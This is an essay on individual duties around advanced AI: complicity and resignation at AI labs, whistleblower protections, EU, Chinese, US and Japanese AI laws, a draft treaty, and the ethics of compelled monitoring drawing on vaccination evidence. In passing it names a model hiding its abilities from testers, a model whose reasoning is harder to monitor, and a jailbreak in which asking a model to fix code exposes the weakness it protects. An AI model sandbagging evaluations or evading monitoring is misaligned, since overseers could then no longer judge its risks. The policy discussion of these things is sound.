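One could object that George is putting his conscience ahead of other people's lives, but this applies only if he would work more slowly than the zealot. If his slowness would save thousands of lives, his discomfort seems a poor reason to let the zealot have the job. If they would work equally fast, nobody is worse off when George refuses, and he has good reason not to spend his life on something he hates.

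Christopher Kutz, an American legal philosopher, goes further in *Complicity* (2000). So many bombers destroyed Dresden in 1945 that one crew's bombs made hardly any difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for it, because he deliberately took part in what the group did. By the same reasoning, a murderer isn't innocent just because another killer was available. Zvi likewise rejects outright the idea that doing something evil is fine if someone else would have done it.

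Kutz and Zvi seem right that being replaceable doesn't excuse someone for taking part. The company's ability to replace Nadia shows at most that her resignation would prevent little harm. She still needs a good reason to take part in the work, other than that another engineer would do it if she left.

### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Even if Alexander and his critics agreed on every figure in the table, some of them would still disagree about Nadia. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that nobody should advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, and that safety-minded people shouldn't work at these companies. She also thinks that a pause by one country or company would make the world safer than no pause, because it would slow development worldwide. Evidence could refute this prediction without refuting her view that nobody should advance dangerous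 capabilities.

Zvi is less absolute. He says building something that might kill everyone seems "deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of its results, but he isn't a deontologist and accepts that the benefits could be large enough to justify it. He wants the people who do it to admit what they are doing and to have a very good reason.

Alexander compares the safety-minded companies to people caught in conflicts they don't want. In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says that war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He also wouldn't ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He argues that the better side isn't obliged to give in when the two sides fail to reach a bargain.

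In another of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Ukraine's soldiers are resisting a danger that somebody else created, while a company racing to build superintelligence is itself creating the danger it fears from its rivals, so on this point Pace's comparison fits better. But the government in his example has already dealt with the cartels, so the citizens no longer have an excuse, and Nadia's rivals are still racing. His example is a good guide to how a state should treat both companies once it can stop them, but it is less useful to an engineer whose government hasn't stopped anyone.

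In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Under Plan C, companies that consider themselves responsible should race ahead, and any company can consider itself responsible. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will race.

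Alexander can reply that his plan first tells everyone to seek a mutual pause, and that there would be no race if they all did. That is true, but each company could still decide too early that the attempt had failed. Irving's rule passes Buterin's test more easily, because if every company paused and resumed only when the others refused to join, all of them would stay paused.

Buterin's test doesn't condemn everyone who works for an AI company, since the world would be better if every company had people looking for dangers in its models. Zvi also rejects Alexander's comparison between building these models and using them. A subscriber contributes a few dollars a month, while Nadia's skill makes the next model more capable. If taking part is wrong, what she does is much worse than what the subscriber does, and worse than what a colleague does by testing the model for flaws.

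### Quitting, refusing, reporting and staying

Nadia has more choices than leaving or carrying on as before. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, lists three things that protect people as AI advances: progress in making it safe, the ability to judge its risks, and restraint in developing its capabilities. An employee who stays to do alignment research contributes to safety progress, one who reports a danger helps others judge the risks, and one who quits or refuses a task contributes to restraint.

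A resignation can influence other staff as well as slow a project. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, because the companies would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi thinks that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, tipped many others into speaking out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned too and said that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

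These examples probably exaggerate what a typical resignation achieves, since journalists don't write about the ones that nobody notices. More than a thousand employees had called for tools to slow AI research two months before Coxon left, so he may have set off something that was about to happen anyway. An engineer who leaves quietly for a better-paid job has little effect of this kind. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In a passage that appears in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says those firms then take more interest in those practices. People who quit over safety should likewise say so, at least to their employer.

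Nadia can refuse the tasks she objects to without losing her influence, but if she refuses alone, her manager can give them to someone else. Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees at different companies refuse together. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and argue that Anthropic will do it first if they don't. The staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company tried. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would build the model first, though Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek might still build one.

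This is a conditional pledge between employees, and it weakens Nadia's excuse for waiting. She may not be obliged to stop alone, but she can easily find out who would stop with her. She should ask soon, because a strike won't achieve much once the company no longer needs the strikers, and the same post warns that AI could begin to make AI researchers obsolete as early as next year.

Nadia's duty to report a danger, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers, doesn't depend on what rivals do, and she should almost always report a serious danger inside the company. Going public takes more courage. Astral Codex Ten says that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and that someone who complains internally before leaking is easy to identify. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking, and the post says the accusations now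 appear to be false. Whether Nadia must also tell outsiders depends on how serious the danger is, whether her managers act, and how well the law would protect her.

Staying can also be right, but the reason has to concern her own work. "My company is better than its rivals" would justify every job at the company, even the most dangerous. An alignment researcher can say that her work makes a catastrophe less likely and that her replacement might do it worse. Nadia trains more capable models, so she can say this only if she accepts most of Alexander's argument: that her company's lead will matter, that its managers will use it for safety, and that her work adds enough to that lead to make a difference. The first claim is uncertain, and the second depends on promises that companies have already changed once. Anyone who doubts them and shares Nadia's view of the danger should stop training more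 capable models, even while rivals continue. She needn't leave the company if it will move her to safety work, as Anthropic has been doing with some of its engineers.

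## What the law requires of individuals today

Nadia, the engineer who trains models she thinks may be dangerous, breaks no AI law by continuing. As of December 2026, the laws on advanced AI place nearly all their duties on companies. None of the EU, Japanese, Chinese or US laws discussed here requires a private person to join a shared AI monitoring programme.

Individuals have some legal duties, which depend on whether they use AI privately, use it for work, build it, or work for a company that builds it. These statutory duties, which a legislature or regulator imposes, differ from the contractual duties a person takes on by accepting a company's terms.

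### Private users

The EU's AI Act regulates "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use them. A private user is neither a provider nor a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) also exempts such people from the Act's obligations for deployers.

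Suppose Marta makes a realistic video of her mayor taking a bribe and posts it online. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats making deepfakes and spreading them on social media as a personal activity, so she doesn't have to label the video as a deepfake, though an advertising company would. She would have to label it if she regularly earned money this way or did it as part of a trade or freelance work. Even if she doesn't have to label it, the mayor could sue her for defamation.

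Marta shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The European Commission seems to have taken a stricter view of publicly posted deepfakes in an earlier draft, judging by Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*. The final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

This year's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Deployers break these bans only if they use a system for one of those purposes, not if they generate such an image by accident.

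Because private users aren't deployers, the wording also seems not to cover a man who makes nude pictures of a former girlfriend at home, though a court might decide otherwise. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) notes that the same conduct can still violate criminal law and that the bans don't prevent a prosecution. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated intimate images in ways likely to cause serious harm.

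Article 8 of Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 says that citizens should try to deepen their understanding of AI and to cooperate with national and local policy on it. Article 7 is firmer and says that businesses that use AI must cooperate. But the Act contains no penalties for either group. If the Japanese government set up a monitoring programme, it could cite Article 8 to encourage people to join, but it couldn't use the Act to fine anyone who declined.

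China goes further, with labelling rules in force since 1 September 2025 that require anyone who posts AI-generated content on an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or give others the tools to do so. The rules set no fines of their own, and regulators and the police handle violations under other laws.

This law comes closer than the others discussed here to requiring ordinary people to take part in a collective AI safety measure. Labels work partly because most people use them. If half of all fakes carried no label, viewers might take the unlabelled half for real. The rules therefore also require platforms to check files for hidden marks and to flag undeclared content as suspected AI output if they find signs of it.

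A user in China can ask a provider for output without a visible label. The provider may agree only after its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the content. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter images, sound, video and text, to verify users' identities before letting them publish anything. A person who refuses the check commits no offence under these rules, but the provider can't let her publish. Rules like this let a government get almost everyone to take part without imposing a duty on users.

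### Professional users

A freelance illustrator in the EU who makes deepfakes for clients is a deployer, and since 2 August 2026 she has had to label them. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so she can't rely on the hidden mark that the provider's software adds. She must also label AI-generated text that she publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although the authorities can take a small firm's size into account.

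If the illustrator instead takes a job at an advertising agency and does the same work under its instructions, the agency has the duty. The European Commission doesn't regard employees as separate deployers. A company also doesn't become a deployer just by commissioning an advertisement, if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what their deployers must do. An employer using such software must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of overseeing it, and tell workers before using it on them. The employer must keep any of the software's logs that it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider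 and the authorities and stop using the software. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

These reports are a small collective safety measure, since one hospital's warning can protect patients at every other hospital using the same system. But the logs stay with the deployer, and nobody searches them together for suspicious patterns across many users, which the companies in the invented monitoring programme would do.

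None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives both dates.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take steps to support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU's lawmakers cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. Both versions of the duty fall on the employer, so an employee who skips the training may be disobeying her manager but isn't breaking the AI Act.

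### Developers

A person who builds AI alone can be a provider under the EU Act, even if she gives her system away. If she launches a chatbot in Europe under her own name, she generally has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Research and testing before release fall outside the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from the labelling rules or the bans.

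The new bans restrict developers more than deployers. A developer may not release a system intended to make the forbidden images. She also may not release one that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them without major technical changes, unless she has built in reasonable safeguards. So she can break the law without intending any misuse, whereas a deployer breaks it only by seeking such images.

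American frontier laws, which cover the most powerful models, leave out nearly all independent developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training at that scale would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, running at 40% of its top speed, and would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

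New York's RAISE Act also binds large frontier developers, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its safety rules don't take effect until 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315, passed this year, as closely related to the California and New York laws. None of the three laws requires ordinary users to do anything.

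The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would create similar rules for the whole country. Its threshold would also be 10²⁶ calculations. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to let licensed outside experts continuously assess their safety work. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend work on it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension on fresh evidence. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and disobeying wilfully would be a crime.

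The bill is not law. The House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would stop states from imposing their own rules in the areas it covers, while the new version would override only weaker state laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

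President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is in effect but voluntary. The companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would damage its reputation and perhaps its relations with the president, while a large developer that ignores SB 53 can owe the state a financial penalty. The accord places no obligations on users or on the companies' employees as individuals.

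### The order to cut off foreign nationals

The US government showed in 2026 that it could restrict access to AI without any new law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered foreign nationals cut off from that model and Claude Mythos 5. According to NDTV, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

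The government used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send abroad. These controls can also apply inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. The order bound Anthropic and placed no duty on its foreign customers. But because Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, American citizens also lost access to a product they were legally allowed to use.

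The government said its reason was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which it had heard about from Amazon. Zvi's *AI #173* describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to fix a piece of code, which reveals the weakness being fixed. Zvi thinks no company could prevent this without making its model bad at programming. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The shutdown proved temporary.

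A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone or by checking customers' identities. Orders like this could make identity checks common even if no law required anyone to show a passport. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents soon afterwards, but one of its employees said this was unrelated to the release of the two models.

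### Employees who report dangers

None of these laws requires an engineer to report a danger at her company to the authorities. The company must report certain incidents, and the law protects some employees who speak up when the company fails to report one, or when they see a danger before anything has gone wrong.

SB 53 itself protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An alignment researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour probably qualifies, but Nadia, who trains them, may not. To be protected, a covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1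 billion in damage, from a single incident.

An employee whose report is protected can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for reporting, and it can't use a confidentiality agreement to keep her silent. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

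Journalists aren't on the list, so an employee who gives a newspaper a document she could safely have sent to the attorney general loses this protection, however serious the danger. Someone in Nadia's position might still have a claim under California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, but the state's labour law already protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general whistleblower law also covers both kinds of report. At the federal level, the draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have protected whistleblowers who work in AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online post, reports that the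 FRONTIER Act as introduced in July dropped this protection. The bill would, however, let members of the public report incidents confidentially.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover these reports until 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The directive protects many kinds of workers, including contractors, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities haven't acted on an earlier report or when the public faces imminent danger.

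People with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on those models. According to eucrim, the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally say within three months what it has done. Even in Europe, though, an engineer is safest when she can point to a rule her employer has broken, which she can't do if her only objection is that nobody should build the next model.

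### Duties that come from a contract

Most private users are more likely to encounter a safety requirement in a company's terms, such as Anthropic's data retention and identity checks, than in a statute. The usual penalty for refusing these requirements is losing the service, and a person who never signs up has no obligation to the company. A statute, however, applies to people whether or not they agreed to it, and they can't avoid it by switching suppliers.

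Breaking a contract can have worse consequences than breaking a law. A programmer who refuses to use a monitored model that her employer requires could lose her job, which for most people would be worse than a small fine. Statutes override contracts, however, so an engineer at a frontier company in California may report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general even if she signed a promise never to discuss her work.

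None of the AI laws described here requires a private person to hold a licence before using a chatbot. According to NDTV, though, Dario Amodei said that some of the first companies to test Mythos told him people should need something like a gun licence to use it. If a law required such a licence, using a powerful model without one could be an offence.

### A treaty that would restrict individuals

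The strictest proposals would apply even to people who never use a company's service. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the institute that supports the conditional pledge to march on Washington, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No government has adopted it. It would bind states, which would have to pass laws binding everyone in their territory.

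The draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model, a hundredth of the amount at which SB 53 begins to apply. It would also ban using more than 10²³ to develop an existing model further. Anyone planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would have to declare it beforehand. Groups of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor.

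An ordinary gaming computer is far below these limits. Sixteen H100 chips cost several hundred thousand dollars and, running nonstop at 40% of their top speed, would take about five years to reach the banned amount. But they would pass 10²² calculations in about 18 days, so a serious hobbyist or small university group could easily have to declare their work.

The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods would let people build dangerous models while staying under the limits. A mathematician who owned no chips could break a law based on the treaty by working out such a method on paper. Chatting with an existing model would remain legal, and the draft wouldn't require users to let anyone record their conversations.

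## When enforcement by law is justified

A government that adopted MIRI's draft treaty would have to punish people who broke the treaty's limits, including people who had never agreed to them. Someone can think that everyone has a moral duty to respect those limits and still doubt that the state should enforce them.

### Why a moral duty is not automatically enforceable

Some duties lose their value when people are forced to perform them. A son ought to phone his lonely mother, but a call the law forces him to make won't comfort her much. This objection to enforcement doesn't apply to shared monitoring, because a compelled user's records are as useful as a volunteer's. It doesn't apply to a halt either, since a compelled halt works as well as a voluntary one, provided nobody can carry on in secret.

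Enforcement can also do more harm than the conduct it prevents. Courts make mistakes, and officials given a power for one purpose may use it for another. Laws are cruder than moral duties. Every developer ought to report a serious flaw in a model's safeguards, but a law that punished people for failing to report any suspected flaw might bury the serious reports under thousands of trivial ones.

Jeremy Waldron has argued that people sometimes have a right to do wrong. For example, a lottery winner who spends everything on champagne and racehorses, and gives nothing to a deserving charity, may act badly without anyone being entitled to stop him. Choosing whom to confide in is plausibly such a right, so a user might be wrong to refuse monitoring and still be entitled to refuse. No such right protects someone who publishes instructions for a weapon.

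### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Savulescu (2020) notes in *Good reasons to vaccinate* that writers usually defend mandatory vaccination on this ground. One such writer compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into a crowd.

A harmless AI user who refuses monitoring isn't attacking anyone. But Mill also thought that people may be compelled to give evidence in court, and to bear their fair share of the common defence or of other joint work that society needs. A monitoring programme might count as such work if it were necessary to prevent deadly attacks, but this would be hard to argue if it were merely useful.

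Mill discussed the sale of poisons, which raises much the same problem as identity checks on AI users. Most buyers had innocent uses for poison, so a ban would have burdened them all to stop a few murderers. He suggested that sellers could instead record the buyer's name and address, the amount sold and the stated purpose. Such a record is far less intrusive than storing everything a customer says for 30 days. But he also warned that governments can abuse a power to prevent crimes more easily than a power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

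Mill allowed society to interfere where there was a "definite risk" of damage to others, but nearly every activity carries some risk. At American accident rates, a ten-mile drive has roughly a 1-in-8-million chance of causing a death. Suppose that publishing a certain AI model has the same chance of causing a pandemic that kills 8 million people. If the law ignored all risks with so low a probability, it would ignore the risk of this pandemic. If it multiplied each probability by the number of people who might die, it would treat publishing the model as seriously as an act that kills one person on average.

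Multiplying seems better in principle, but nobody has statistics on pandemics caused by AI. An official could put the chance at 1 in 8 million or 1 in 8 billion, and either figure would be hard to disprove. *Spoonful of honey or a gallon of vinegar?*, a paper on vaccinating healthcare workers, says that coercive measures should address serious risks and not merely "speculative, theoretical or remote" ones. A government can partly meet this standard by explaining how the harm would happen and testing the steps it can test safely, such as whether the model gives a novice accurate instructions. A small risk supported by such tests is a better reason for compulsion than a larger one based on a guess.

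In the invented case of ten million users, the 1-in-100,000 chance that any one of them is dangerous reflects only what the company doesn't know about her. A harmless user, like the airport passenger who has no weapon, may have reason to accept a brief check, but she isn't comparable to a drunk driver, who endangers people.

### Enforcement as a source of assurance

The law can also help people who would gladly comply if they could rely on others to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma that Amir and Beth faced over a safety feature, Amir scored 1 point more by refusing than by complying if Beth complied, and 3 points more if she didn't. A guaranteed penalty of more than 3 points for refusing would make complying better for him in both cases, so he would no longer have to guess what she would do. If inspectors caught only half of those who refused, the penalty would have to be more than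 6 points.

The penalty gives Amir a reason to comply, and because Beth faces it too, it protects him from being exploited when he does. An executive who would stop dangerous work if her rivals stopped can therefore welcome a law that compels all of them, including her. Juvshik made a similar argument in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* in 2023, after thousands of researchers and technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. The pause had no enforcement mechanism, so companies that ignored it could get ahead while still benefiting from other companies' caution. Juvshik concluded that rules on AI must be enforceable, with heavy fines or shutdowns and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

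This argument is weaker for monitoring, because a user who accepts monitoring doesn't need protection from other users who refuse it. Assurance that others will comply also means little to someone who thinks the programme is useless, because forcing everybody to join won't make it work.

### Experiments with punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether penalties sustain cooperation, using a game in which group members could pay to punish one another. The payoffs were the same as in the common-project game that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr ran with 44 students, so someone who kept all 20 of his tokens ended up 12 tokens better off than if he had contributed them. The published version, *Cooperation and Punishment*, describes 18 groups whose members changed every round and 10 whose members stayed together. Both kinds played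 ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

Players punished others even though it brought them no material benefit, and they punished more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. In groups that stayed together, about half the players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while more than 80% contributed everything in the last round with it.

Fehr and Gächter ran another version in 2002, in which players met new people every round and so couldn't build a reputation. According to *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a Macmillan textbook summary, a player could give up one unit of money to take three from somebody else. Four units spent on punishment were enough to wipe out the 12 that a complete free-rider gained. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

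These results fit the assurance argument. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports that contributions usually decline because many conditional cooperators give slightly less than others do. If penalties keep the worst free-riders contributing, the others have less reason to cut back.

The players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, though, so they could tell whom to punish. Even so, when Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the game in 16 places around the world in 2008, players in some cities often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and punishment increased cooperation much less there. An AI safety law could easily have the same problem if officials couldn't tell who was breaking it.

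### What COVID certificates achieved

In the summer of 2021, France, Germany and Italy began requiring people to show proof of vaccination, recovery from COVID-19 or a recent negative test before entering many public places, such as restaurants. This was milder than a legal duty to be vaccinated, since a person who objected to vaccination could take tests or stay out of those places.

*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) estimates what uptake would have been without the certificates, using a model of how new products spread through a population. The table shows the share of the whole population, including children, that had received at least one dose by the end of 2021.

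| | Estimate without certificates | Actual uptake | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 65.2% | 78.2% | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Germany | 67.3% | 73.5% | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |
| Italy | 70.4% | 80.1% | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) |

These figures imply that more than a third of the French people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated got vaccinated because of certificates, but only about a fifth of the Germans did. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that the extra vaccinations prevented about 4,000 deaths in France by the end of the year, or one for every 2,200 extra people vaccinated. The effect on vaccination was smaller among people over 60, at 8.9 percentage points in France and 4.4 in Italy, although they were in the most danger.

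The study can't prove that certificates caused the whole increase, because its estimate depends on the assumption that no other shock changed people's willingness to get vaccinated. Oliu-Barton and colleagues report two estimates from other methods that differ somewhat, though both cover shorter periods. These put the effect at 8 and 12.8 points in France, 4.7 and 2.5 in Germany, and 12.1 and 6.6 in Italy. A review of the wider research, *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to greater uptake or willingness to be vaccinated.

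The evidence for stronger compulsion is less consistent. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* reports that after countries introduced mandates for all or part of the population, daily doses rose temporarily or after a delay in some countries, did not change significantly in others, and declined continuously in Austria. Austria's general mandate is a poor test of penalties because the government suspended it in March 2022 before issuing any fines.

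Compulsion can also provoke people into resisting, which psychologists call reactance. Rains and Richards reported that US states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned such mandates. But in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, Fitzgerald (2024) found that this result depended on an adjustment that compared states with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate. If mandates raise that rate, the adjustment would tend to match mandate states with states whose residents were already keener on vaccines, making flu vaccine uptake in the mandate states look low by comparison. When Fitzgerald removed the adjustment, the mandate states had higher uptake of both vaccines. He warns that this comparison doesn't show that mandates caused the difference.

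A more recent study, *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea of reactance. It reports that first-dose vaccinations increased where American governors banned proof-of-vaccination requirements by executive order. Some people may have been more willing to get vaccinated once they knew that nobody could demand it.

Moderate pressure probably persuaded many people to get vaccinated, but it worked unevenly. The implications for AI monitoring are less clear. Someone who got vaccinated reluctantly was as well protected as a volunteer. But if a law made ten million people accept monitoring, nearly all of them would be harmless, and the hundred people whose records matter would have the strongest reason to use another model. High participation would therefore be much weaker evidence that a monitoring law works than that a vaccination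 campaign does.

### Tests for compulsion

Public health experts have long had to decide when the state may override a person's refusal. Savulescu thinks there is a strong case for mandatory vaccination if the threat to public health is grave, the vaccine is safe and effective, a mandate has a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than the alternatives, and the level of coercion is proportionate.

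Savulescu stressed that applying these conditions requires value judgements. By September 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 877 people per million in Belgium, one of the worst-hit countries. He accepted that some people might not consider even this grave enough for a mandate, though he thought governments would probably impose one against an illness that killed 10% of people of all ages. For a new vaccine with uncertain risks, he suggested that paying people might be better than compelling them.

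His proportionality condition compares a policy with the next best option, not with doing nothing. If a voluntary campaign would save 900 lives and a mandate would save 1,000, the extra 100 lives have to justify the added coercion. By the same comparison, a monitoring law may be harder to justify if companies could catch most attackers without it.

In 2002 James Childress and colleagues proposed five conditions for public health measures that override values such as liberty or privacy. The measure must be likely to work, and its benefits must outweigh the values it infringes. It must be necessary, so a government should prefer offering tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment over detaining them. It must infringe those values as little as possible, so a government that has to disclose private information should disclose only what is needed, and only to those who need it.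 Officials must also explain the measure publicly to the people it affects.

American courts have been less demanding. In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said that an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused and was fined $5. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. The Court said that judges should strike down a health law only if it had no real or substantial relation to public health or plainly violated people's rights. It did not require the city to show that milder measures had failed.

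That deference had a terrible consequence in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), where the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* in allowing Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". A fine for refusing a vaccine during an epidemic has little in common with sterilisation, but the judges treated both as sacrifices the state could demand for the public good.

The European Court of Human Rights looked more closely at the burdens in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law required parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička was fined about €110 for refusing some of the vaccines for his two children, and nursery schools turned away the children of other parents who had refused. By 16 votes to one, the judges held that the law interfered with private life but was necessary in a democratic society. They gave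 weight to the consensus among medical experts, the modest fine and the medical exemptions. They also noted that nobody had been vaccinated by force, that children could still go to primary school, and that parents could challenge the decisions in court.

One of the nine diseases was tetanus, which doesn't spread from person to person, so the judgment relies partly on society's duty to protect children and not only on the risk of infecting others. It doesn't justify compelling adults for just any good purpose. *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* explains that European proportionality requires authorities to balance all the competing interests and leave the core of each right intact.

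| Condition | Savulescu | Childress and colleagues | *Jacobson* | *Vavřička* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Grave threat to public health | Benefits that outweigh the infringement | Smallpox epidemic | Pressing social need |
| Effective measure | Safe and effective vaccine | Likely to achieve its goal | Real or substantial relation to public health | Expert support for vaccination |
| Failure of milder means | Better than the alternatives | Necessary | Not required | State could reasonably judge voluntary vaccination insufficient |
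| Bearable burdens | Proportionate coercion | Least possible infringement | Small fine | Small fine, limited exclusion and exemptions |
| Independent review | Not listed | Public explanation | Courts, with great deference | Courts |

The tests overlap most in requiring that the danger be serious and that the measure help. They differ on how hard a government must look for a milder measure, and only the legal cases provide a judge who can overrule the government. Independent review is especially important for AI, because the agency or company that runs a monitoring programme may be the only one that knows how often the programme fails.

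### Making the monitoring programme compulsory

Suppose a law requires all ten million users in the invented case to accept monitoring. If the software again flags 90 of the 100 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent people, only about 1 in 112 flagged users is dangerous. The share is this low, even though the software correctly classifies 99.9% of innocent users, because innocent users vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

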